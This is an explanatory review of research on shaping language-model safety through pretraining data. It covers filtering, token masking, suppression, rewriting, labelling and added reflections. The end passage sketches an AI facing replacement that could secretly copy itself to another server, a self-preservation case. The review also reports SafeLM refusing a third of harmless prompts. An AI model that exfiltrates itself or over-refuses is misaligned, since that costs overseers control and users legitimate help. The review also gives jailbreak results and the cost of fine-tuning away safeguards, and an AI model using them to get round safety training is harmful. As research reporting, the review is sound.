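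The evidence for filtering is clearer for image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on different sets of up to about 8 million captioned images, of which between 0% and 9.6% were unsafe, mostly because of weapons, nudity or violence. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of them designed to produce unsafe images. The unsafe share of the output rose from 16.6% for the cleanest training set to 26.4% for the most contaminated, while on ordinary prompts it stayed near 1% for every model. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. Fine-tuning on a small set of entirely safe, attractive pictures made every model less safe. The model trained on the cleanest set remained the safest, although its unsafe share rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. In the 4chan experiment, later training reversed the order, but that training had a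 different purpose. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned for appearance and did not test whether safety training works better on a contaminated model.

### Larger models and unfiltered text

How much ability a model loses from filtering may depend on its size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, from May 2026, compares unfiltered Common Crawl text with five filtered versions of it. The filters select for language, repetition, common English words and general quality, and the strictest leaves 2.1% of the text. The researchers trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, often with many passes over the same sample.

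The smallest model did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. For models of 330 million parameters or more, the filtered text was better at first, but the unfiltered text was better after enough training. A filtered sample is smaller, so a model uses it up sooner, while a larger and messier sample still has something new for the model to learn. For a model with a billion parameters, the unfiltered text became better than text from a standard set of filters after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion.

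The researchers then tried adding junk, such as extra web pages with each page's words shuffled into random order. The 15-million-parameter model got worse, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than it had without the shuffled pages, even with four times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" and "France" near each other, which a large enough model can use.

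From these runs, the researchers estimate that training on all of the 240 trillion tokens in their Common Crawl pool would beat training on data selected by the standard filters at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs to date, so quality filtering is still worthwhile for now. The 10³⁰ figure depends on a long extrapolation from samples thousands of times smaller than the full pool.

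Their explanation resembles the idea of superposition. In a simplified mathematical model, the network has to learn several unrelated tasks, some useful and some not. If it has at least as many dimensions as tasks, it can handle each one separately, and the useless tasks do no harm. With fewer dimensions, the useless tasks interfere with the useful ones. The Welch bound also falls as dimensions are added. For 12 features, it drops from 0.43 with four dimensions to 0.21 with eight.

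This raises a doubt about applying the 4chan result to large models. If a bigger network has more room to keep toxicity separate from other concepts, it may be easy to steer without extra toxic text, and the benefit seen at a billion parameters could shrink. But bigger networks also learn more concepts, so toxicity may overlap with them just as much. Repeating the experiment with the same 4chan mixtures at several model sizes could settle the question.

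*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* argues against filtering on grounds of capability, not safety. None of its five filters scores text for toxicity. The researchers measured loss on three collections of relatively clean text and gave the models a few tests of science and common sense. They did no post-training and did not check whether the models produced abuse or complied with harmful requests.

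They do expect text with wrong continuations, such as a page that gives the capital of France as Copenhagen, to harm even large models. Such pages seem to be rare in Common Crawl. In a small check of pages related to exam questions, those supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one. An insult, by contrast, is usually the right continuation of its page, so a large model could learn to reproduce it without scoring worse on any of these tests.

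## Experiments that remove dangerous knowledge

Several groups have removed documents on a hazardous subject before training, so that the model has no knowledge of it to reveal, however someone words a request. This matters most for open-weight models because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, refusal training and input filters can only work while people use a model through an interface that its developer monitors.

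Filtering can leave a model largely ignorant of a subject, and teaching it that subject later takes more effort than removing a refusal, though that effort was still small in most of these tests. These results support a weaker claim than the one the University of Oxford (2025) made when announcing *Deep Ignorance*, which was that filtering left the model with "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training.

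### What a "33% reduction" means

Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data without the text that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about CBRN weapons. Both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering reduced harmful capabilities by 33%, as measured by WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

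The model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or by 2.9 percentage points. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would still score about 25%. Anthropic therefore counts only the part of the score above 25%:

share of capability kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model lost 33% of the above-chance score. Subtracting the score expected from guessing is reasonable, but it can make a small change sound large. Suppose each model took a test of 1,000 questions, answered some correctly without guessing, and guessed the rest at random. The unfiltered model, with 337 right, would have answered about 116 without guessing, and the filtered model, with 308 right, about 77. The filter removed a third of the model's knowledge of these subjects, but the model had little to begin with.

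The filtered model showed no significant drop on tests of ordinary chemistry and biology, general knowledge, code and prose. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some filter thresholds and falling at others.

Anthropic could not choose a classifier from accuracy scores alone. It had no labelled documents, so it had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful and harmless ones. Sonnet was slightly better at telling them apart than a much smaller model trained for the task. Reading the whole corpus with Sonnet would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues tried combining the two. The combined filter failed, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the ones Sonnet wrote. In the end, they used the small classifier alone.

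### A two-step filter for dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues had a larger effect with a design that used less computing. They used a language model to pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers on risky areas of biology, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents containing at least two of these terms went on to a classifier, which assessed the text itself. The simple word search cleared more than nine tenths of the documents, so the classifier processed only the rest. Building and running both steps took at most 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

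The blocklist was deliberately broad. On a test set that included web pages, it caught 98% of the risky documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccines", which are common in ordinary scientific writing. The classifier was meant to keep some of these harmless documents from being removed.

The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, including 50 billion in mid-training, and tested them on the biology part of WMDP. Some of its questions can be answered without knowing biology. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, and three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers dropped those 405 questions. They also made a second version of the test that hides the options and checks to which of the four answers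 the model assigns the highest probability. A model with no knowledge should score about 25% on either version.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Hidden options | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist in pretraining, both steps in mid-training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both steps throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

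By Anthropic's formula, these filters removed 42% to 50% of the models' above-chance score on multiple-choice questions, and 84% to 100% when the options were hidden. The filtered models may still do better than chance on multiple choice because they can rule out implausible options without knowing the answer.

A filtered model might also score poorly because it has seen fewer exam questions. To check this, the researchers gave a filtered and an unfiltered model nearly 99,000 practice documents in multiple-choice format, after removing any that the biology blocklist flagged. Both models improved by about two points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

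Filtering has not always worked this well. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers found it ineffective for gpt-oss, and suggest that the details of a filter matter a great deal.

### Teaching the subject afterwards

Methods applied after training can lower test scores as much as filtering does. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a subject. It worked better than filtering on the multiple-choice test. But the knowledge soon returned when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model further on unrelated Wikipedia text. The filtered models learned no dangerous biology from the same text.

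In a harder test, the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers, more than ten times as much training as models protected only by post-training methods. None of the earlier studies the researchers compared had run more than 3,000 steps.

That is a lot of text, but training on it takes very little computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that a single run of this kind costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to train a model for a hundred steps could also train it for thousands more. They think the main obstacle is finding the right text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous text could be harder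 to assemble.

Maiwald and colleagues' estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. If both research teams are right, filtering is a real obstacle to someone who lacks the documents and the expertise to select them, but a minor one to a group that has both.

### When the prompt supplies the facts

A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 difficult questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An AI agent with web search could retrieve such text itself, so filtering may offer little protection when the information is easy to find online.

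The researchers reply that in such cases a person could run the same search, so the model adds limited help. This reply is weaker if the person can find the papers but can't understand them, because a model that explains them well could help a lot.

Circuit breaking did stop models from using the supplied abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But none of the defenses worked when the researchers both trained a model on the subject and supplied the abstracts.

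For a closed model, the ability to use supplied facts can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter dual-use biology out of the training data, then give the model access to a database of that material only when it serves trusted users. A vaccine researcher would get full answers, while an anonymous user would get a model that had never learned the material.

### Filtering single tokens

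Removing a whole document also removes everything harmless in it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filter individual tokens instead. For example, their filter might remove a phrase about food poisoning from an article on growing vegetables indoors and leave the rest.

The experiments tested two ways of filtering individual tokens. The first, called loss masking, lets the model read the unwanted tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. The second, called removal, also replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps the surrounding sentences coherent, but the model may learn something about the unwanted words from reading them.

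The researchers removed medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities that a filter could measurably reduce. Medicine requires a lot of factual knowledge, and there are standard exams to test it. It is also closely related to biology, which the researchers wanted the models to keep, so they could measure how much harmless knowledge each filter removed.

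No existing dataset labelled single tokens as medical, so Rathi and Radford created labels using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features people can interpret. They marked tokens that strongly activated medical features, along with related neighboring tokens, and trained a small classifier on these labels. Among models that performed equally poorly on medicine, those trained with token filtering were better at biology than those trained with document filtering.

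Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. To measure this, the researchers estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one:

slowdown = computing used for the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to match it

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. Larger unfiltered models learn more medicine from their data, while filtered models have little medical text to learn from.

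The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the trend. The largest model used roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so the researchers probably reached 7,000 by extrapolating to models smaller than any they trained. But other tests also showed a large effect. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

Filtering was also harder to undo than unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. For the largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much medical text as undoing a leading unlearning method, while undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much. *Deep Ignorance* found a more than tenfold advantage for filtering, but the two studies compared filtering against different methods and measured recovery differently.

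Rathi and Radford caution that the trend with size could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a handful in its prompt.

### Recovery for under $80

Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested filtering on protein language models. These models learn to fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, much as some language models learn to fill in missing words. Scientists use them to predict what a mutation will do, but the models could also help someone design a dangerous virus, so some developers of biological models already filter their training data. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

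The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. The effect of filtering again grew with model size. Among the unfiltered models, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations was 0.196 higher in the largest model than in the smallest. Among the models trained without viral proteins, it was 0.071 higher, or 36% of the unfiltered gain. For proteins from other organisms, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

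Further training on viral proteins restored almost all the lost performance. Even for the largest model, the computing cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

The estimate leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are public. If the removed data were hard to obtain, recovery would be harder too. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mainly on those families, and the models could infer little about them from the families that remained. Restricting access to data on a few dangerous families might therefore limit what models can learn about them. However, the researchers trained only one model per setting and measured how well it predicted properties of viral proteins, not whether it could help someone cause harm.

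### Suppressing a subject during training

Filtering withholds text from a model. *DETER*, from the Swiss university EPFL, goes further by using some of the removed text to train the model against the subject. The researchers filtered out the most medical documents, which held 20% of the tokens, and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most medical of the removed documents. This step made the model worse at predicting them. In simplified form:

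ordinary step: new parameters = old parameters − *r* × gradient of the loss on kept text

suppression step: new parameters = old parameters + *c* × *r* × gradient of the loss on medical text

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss and adding it raises the loss. The learning rate is *r*, and *c* sets the strength of the suppression.

To see how long the effect lasted, the researchers trained each finished model on medical papers until it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens that took.

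| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, the amount of text needed with suppression was more than twenty times the amount needed with document filtering alone. Suppression barely affected the model's predictions of general text but made the model somewhat worse at biology.

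The amounts are still small in absolute terms. The largest filtered model needed about 75,000 words of medical text to catch up, roughly the length of a novel. With suppression, it needed about 1.6 million words, or about 20 novels, which is 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

Filtering seems far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where models withstood about 300 million tokens. This is probably partly because the studies used different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical papers as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer factual questions. When *DETER* used medical exam questions instead, the suppressed model remained behind the filtered one to the end of the test. The ratios within each study are therefore more informative than token counts compared between studies.

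As well as filtering, O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about dangerous biology. Adding them didn't clearly improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' test scores, possibly because the false documents still made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

*DETER* uses medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, for the same reasons as Rathi and Radford. Its largest model has only about a billion parameters, too few for a useful test of dangerous abilities. But medicine is a much broader subject than a particular weapon. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering gives lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes a niche topic. This may be because a model can fill a narrow gap from the related science left in its data. Offensive hacking may be even harder to isolate,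 because defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Removing a subject from the training data made models ignorant of it, usually more durably than post-training methods did. The experiments on toxic text seem to conflict with this result. Filtering out toxic text made models less abusive at first, but in the 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues, models trained on some toxic text were less toxic after post-training than models trained on none.

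O'Brien and colleagues tested two assistants with 1.7 billion parameters from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. When the researchers trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, the filtered ones resisted only slightly better, but they were considerably more likely to comply when the prompt contained examples of compliance. The researchers warn that larger models may behave differently.

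The result fits their hypothesis that filtering works on precise facts found in few documents, but not on what they call propensities, such as being toxic or trying to comply with a harmful request. A model that has learned to follow instructions can try to follow a harmful one even if it has never seen an example, though its answer may be useless.

Rathi and Radford's work on refusals suggests a further explanation. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. A model filtered by token removal refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. They think the distinction was easy to learn because the model only had to separate words it had been trained on from words it hadn't. Toxicity is harder to separate because the words in an insult also appear in harmless text. Their filtered models also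 had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer might be able to make a model refuse a whole subject that was removed from its training data, but not only part of that subject.

The method of filtering matters too. After document filtering, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

The evidence for O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis comes mostly from comparing experiments that differ in other ways. Their biology models were four times as large as the assistants from *Safety Pretraining* and had no assistant training. Exams also measure something different from compliance. In a fairer test, researchers would train otherwise identical models, removing a body of facts from one model's training data and examples of a tendency from another's. They would then give all the models the same post-training and measure how much further training it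 took to bring back the facts or the tendency.

Such a test would also need to separate the effects of precision and rarity, since dangerous facts in the training data are both precise and rare. Researchers could invent some facts and a habit of speech, then add each to a few documents in one version of the data and to many in another. They could run the same imperfect filter on both versions, train a model on each, and compare what the models learned. If the habit disappeared as completely as the facts when both were rare, and the facts survived as well as the habit when both were common, rarity would explain the pattern better than the difference between knowledge and propensities.

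## Experiments that rewrite, label or add text instead of removing it

Several groups have tried rewriting harmful pages, labeling them, changing how the model learns from them, or adding new text, instead of deleting the pages. In most comparisons, these methods made models safer than filtering did. But the models were small, and the protection was usually weak against anyone able to retrain them.

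To see how the methods differ, suppose a web crawl contains this invented post:

> Old people are idiots. I rang my neighbour, said I was from her bank, and she read out her card number. The trick is to sound bored.

A toxicity classifier would probably flag only the first sentence, although the other two are more useful to a criminal.

### Rewriting harmful pages

*Safety Pretraining*, by Maini and colleagues, combines several of these methods in SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers first had a version of GPT-4 score 10,000 web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), then trained a small classifier to imitate those scores. A larger language model also scored the pages, and each page received the higher of its two scores. Minder and colleagues found many false alarms in the small classifier's output, but in this method a false alarm often leads to an unnecessary rewrite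 rather than the loss of a page.

For pages scored 1 to 3, the researchers had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B write a new version that explains why the subject is sensitive. They told it to make every sentence safe to read on its own, and used 12 different prompts to produce formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. The new versions came to about 100 billion tokens. The invented post might become:

> Some criminals phone older people and pretend to work for their bank. They sound bored so that the call seems routine. If a caller asks for your card number, hang up and ring the bank yourself.

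This version keeps the useful fact about how the fraud works, but rewriting can also lose facts. In one of the paper's examples, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent tells a child that lynching was a painful part of history connected to racism. The excerpt printed in the paper leaves out Duluth, the year and the fact that people bought such postcards as souvenirs.

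The researchers turned pages scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In a dialogue based on the invented post, a user might ask for a script for getting card numbers out of pensioners. The assistant would politely decline, explain that this is fraud, and offer to help write a warning leaflet. The researchers often replaced the words "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations so that the model would see many kinds of people refusing.

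Finally, they had Llama turn these dialogues into articles that teach a moral lesson, such as:

> Fraud takes more than money. Many victims feel ashamed, and some stop answering the phone even to their families.

### Labelling harmful text

Labels were an earlier alternative to deletion. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a toxicity classifier called Detoxify to score every sentence in a training set of 3.3 billion tokens. In front of each sentence they put one of two special tokens, meaning "good" or "bad". The invented post would become:

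> *(bad)* Old people are idiots. *(good)* I rang my neighbour, said I was from her bank, and she read out her card number. *(good)* The trick is to sound bored.

The model then learns, by ordinary next-token prediction, what kind of sentence follows each label. To generate text, the developer starts the model's output with the "good" token, which makes toxic sentences less likely.

In a model of 124 million parameters, labelling lowered the average toxicity score of text the model wrote without a prompt from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The labelled model was also slightly better than an ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering also worked well against unwanted text, but in Korbak and colleagues' other two tasks, which measured leaks of personal data and badly formatted Python code, it reduced general ability more than any other method. Introducing the labels only for the last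 half or tenth of training worked less well than using them throughout.

The toxicity result has the same weakness as the 2023 filtering experiments, because the same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output. The protection was also incomplete. When the researchers had another language model search for prompts that drew out toxic replies, the replies grew more toxic through all ten rounds, though they stayed far less toxic than the ordinary model's. Google later used such labels in PaLM 2, a much larger model. According to Korbak and colleagues, it got good results on toxicity by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining data.

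SafeLM's label is simpler. Maini and colleagues used a single marker token meaning "potentially unsafe content" and inserted it at random positions in harmful text, at a rate of 5% of the text's length. They never put it in safe text. The invented post, at about 35 tokens, would get two markers:

> Old people are idiots. I rang my neighbour, *(marker)* said I was from her bank, and she read out her card number. *(marker)* The trick is to sound bored.

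A model trained on such text learns to expect the marker when a passage is harmful. SafeBeam, the search procedure that comes with SafeLM, uses this expectation as a warning. It is a variant of beam search, in which a program develops several possible answers at once. At each step, ordinary beam search extends every partial answer with likely next tokens and keeps the most probable results. SafeBeam first checks how likely the model is to produce the marker next after each candidate. It drops the half of the candidates with the highest marker probabilities, then keeps the most probable of the rest. With invented numbers and room for two candidates, the two procedures differ as follows:

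| Candidate | Probability | Chance of marker next | Beam search | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | Kept | Dropped |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | Kept | Kept |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | Dropped | Kept |
| D | 0.10 | 0.25 | Dropped | Dropped |

SafeBeam compares candidates only with one another, so it would keep two of the four even if all were harmful, and it might drop the best one if all were harmless.

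### What each part of Safety Pretraining contributed

Before any post-training, an ordinary model complied with 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model with 11%. After the same kind of safety training, both had attack success rates close to zero. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The ordinary model's attack success rate rose to 38.8%, while the rate for the model trained with the full method was 8.4%.

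The table shows how the rate after mathematics training changed as the researchers added each part:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral-education articles | 20.0% |
| Full method, with marker and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

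Training on only the safest pages was worse than training on everything. The researchers think this is because the model never saw harmful text and so didn't learn how to respond to it. But removing every page scored 1 or higher also removes a lot of useful, mildly sensitive writing, and the researchers didn't include a model that lost the same amount of harmless text in the comparison.

In Maini and colleagues' figures, moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than the refusal dialogues (8.5), the rewritten pages (10.2) or the last step, which added the marker and SafeBeam (11.6). They nevertheless say that moral education brought the largest gain. Each part was added on top of the earlier ones, so their contributions might have differed in another order. The refusal dialogues closely resemble post-training data, so some of their benefit may come simply from showing the model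 many more refusals.

Using the marker only during fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, gave a rate of about 30%. The marker's effect therefore seems to depend on the model seeing it in a wide range of text.

Maini and colleagues found no increase in SafeLM's refusals of harmless requests on their own test. Minder and colleagues later found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice the rate of their own models. When they gave SafeLM's base model different post-training, refusals of harmless prompts fell to 17.3% but attacks succeeded more often, so some of SafeLM's apparent safety came from refusing too much.

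SafeLM also did badly against more determined attacks. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, fine-tuned it on harmful requests with harmful answers, which raised its attack success rate above 75%. With SafeBeam switched on, the rate was still above 60%. The 8.4% figure therefore shows only that SafeLM's safeguards survive harmless fine-tuning.

### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

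A model trained on labelled abuse still learns to write abuse. Someone who controls the start of its output could use Korbak and colleagues' "bad" token to ask for it. To avoid this, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, left toxic text in the training data but changed the loss. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, the loss at each position is:

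ordinary token: −log *p*

toxic token, masked version: 0

toxic token, unlikelihood version: −log(1 − *p*)

Masking would leave the text of the invented post unchanged but alter how training treats its first sentence. The model would not be trained to predict "idiots", but it would still use the word as context when predicting the harmless sentences that follow. To predict them well, it would have to learn something about what the insult means.

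The unlikelihood version goes further by penalising the model for assigning probability to the toxic word. If the model gives "idiots" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 0.01, so training pushes the probability down.

The masked version uses the loss masking that Rathi and Radford tried on medical text. They wanted the model to learn nothing from the masked words, whereas Wang and colleagues rely on the model learning from them.

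They tested both versions by repeating the last 4 billion tokens of Olmo-1B's pretraining with about 5% of the text replaced by Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. With ordinary training, the model wrote much more toxic text. With either version of the new loss, it wrote less toxic text than with ordinary training and was better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. The original Olmo-1B, which had not seen the Reddit documents, wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising it. The same pattern held after a short round of post-training on example answers.

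Wang and colleagues also included a control that the 4chan experiment lacked. They trained one model on only the non-toxic sentences from Reddit, and it became no better at recognising toxicity. So for detection, at least, the benefit came from the toxic text and not just from more exposure to informal conversation.

Korbak and colleagues had earlier found that an unlikelihood penalty made a model very resistant to prompts designed to draw out abuse, but bad at predicting ordinary text. Wang and colleagues applied the penalty only to sentences that the classifier rated as almost certainly toxic, but their model still predicted harmless Reddit text worse than the masked version did, with a perplexity of 17.9 compared with 17.1. The masked version also performed better with larger amounts of toxic text.

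A second experiment fine-tuned Olmo-1B on facts about invented authors and treated their names as the risky tokens. This setup stands in for copyrighted text, which a developer might want a model to know about but not reproduce.

| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
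| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often used names because it copied them from the questions. The models trained with the new loss mostly wrote "he" or "she" instead. They still got many of the facts right, though fewer than the model trained with the ordinary loss.

This makes the method a poor fit for dangerous knowledge. A model can learn a fact from the words around a masked name, so a developer would have to find and mask everything that reveals the fact. This is less of a problem for insults, where the wording itself is harmful. Wang and colleagues did not test whether jailbreaks or further fine-tuning could bring the toxic output back.

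### Rewriting only the toxic words

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to rewrite toxic passages while keeping their meaning. The first sentence of the invented post might become "Some older people are too trusting", and the rest would stay the same. The method targets offensive language, so the fraud would remain in the data.

A language model rewrites each text with help from a small second model trained on hate speech. At each step, the program compares the two models' predictions and lowers the scores of the tokens that the hate-speech model favours most. It produces several versions of each text and picks the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original.

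Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the rewritten text. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic fell from 42% to 18%. The method also reduced toxicity in three larger models. All four models had already finished pretraining on ordinary text, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a developer rewrote the pretraining data. As in Korbak and colleagues' work, Detoxify helped produce the training text and also scored the results.

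### Harmful answers from harmless text

Even perfect rewriting might not be enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. *Beyond Safe Data* tests this in an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. The model is allowed to say that drug B causes heart failure, since a patient may need to know, but not to answer someone who asks which drug would cause heart failure in another person.

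The researchers trained small models from scratch on different versions of this world's text. A model trained without any statements of the harmful kind could still work out the answers by reversing the acceptable statements. After refusal training, it gave harmful answers to 30.6% of requests when the researchers wrote the first word of its reply, and to 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings instead of removing them led to higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

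These results weaken the case for rewriting, but the researchers designed the world so that reversing a statement would reveal the harmful answer, and real harmful knowledge may be harder to infer. Their rewrites also followed a fixed template, whereas SafeLM's were varied and detailed.

Their own method teaches the model to check its text as it writes. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words and had a safety classifier add a verdict after each one. The invented post would keep its wording and gain an ending:

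> Old people are idiots. I rang my neighbour, said I was from her bank, and she read out her card number. The trick is to sound bored. *(Verdict: unsafe, illegal acts. End of text.)*

The document ends there, so the model learns to stop after an unsafe verdict. In the artificial world, adding verdicts to the filtered text cut the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy on ordinary questions was 75.0%.

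The researchers also trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu with verdicts added. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, its attack success rate was 7% in a setting where the developer runs the fine-tuning service, mixes in a few safety examples, and starts every answer in a way that prompts a verdict. Without the last two measures, which nobody can enforce on a downloaded model, the rate was 79.5%.

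### Adding written reflections

A verdict tells the model that a passage is unsafe without giving a reason. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder and colleagues instead added short comments written from the point of view of the assistant they wanted. A reflection on the invented post might read:

> I wouldn't help with this. She gave out her card number because she trusted the caller, and I don't want anyone to exploit that trust.

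The researchers wrote a "constitution" of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and power. They gave it to a language model, which wrote reflections on 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the training set. Half of this text had scored 3 or higher on SafeLM's classifier, and the other half was a random sample of lower-scoring text. Using both kinds prevents the assistant's voice from appearing only in harmful contexts.

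The reflections average 53 tokens. Each one appears at a random point in its document and responds only to the text before that point. The special token that introduces each reflection also introduces the assistant's answers in post-training. The model predicts the rest of the document without access to the reflection.

Minder and colleagues trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, with and without reflections. They then trained every model on the same 300,000 example conversations, written to express the same constitution. On 678 four-option questions about which action fits the constitution, the model with reflections throughout pretraining scored 66.7%, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. In separate moral dilemmas involving AI, it chose the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Jailbreaks also worked on it less often, and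 it did not refuse harmless requests more often.

A model that learned nothing from harmful documents did not improve comparably on the dilemmas. A model that saw reflections only in mid-training did not either, although those reflections were enough to make it resistant to jailbreaks.

The reflections had little effect until post-training. At the end of pretraining, the models scored 52.1% and 49.3% on the constitution questions, a difference that could be due to chance, and the gap on the dilemmas was 2.8 points. Both gaps widened after training on the matching example conversations, which the researchers believe linked the character in the reflections to the assistant. When they trained on the original answers to the same questions instead, most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared.

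In smaller models, replacing the reflections with summaries or third-person comments removed most of the gain on the constitution questions. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that any extra text about harmful documents would have helped.

The gains were uneven, though. The ordinary model did best on dilemmas about accepting human changes to an AI's behavior or goals. Minder and colleagues measured values by the probability a model gave to each listed option, because models this small often hedge when answering freely. Resistance to jailbreaks was easy to lose. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, every model's attack success rate on a set of direct requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples prevented this.

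### Adding stories about AI

Tice and colleagues left the harmful text alone and added new documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they tested whether a model's behavior depends on how its training data portrays AI. If the data consisted of nothing but the invented post, their method would keep the post and add something like this:

> The company told its AI system that a newer model would replace it on Monday. The system had found a way to copy itself to another server. It reported the security gap and finished its handover notes.

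In the opposite version, the system would secretly copy itself.

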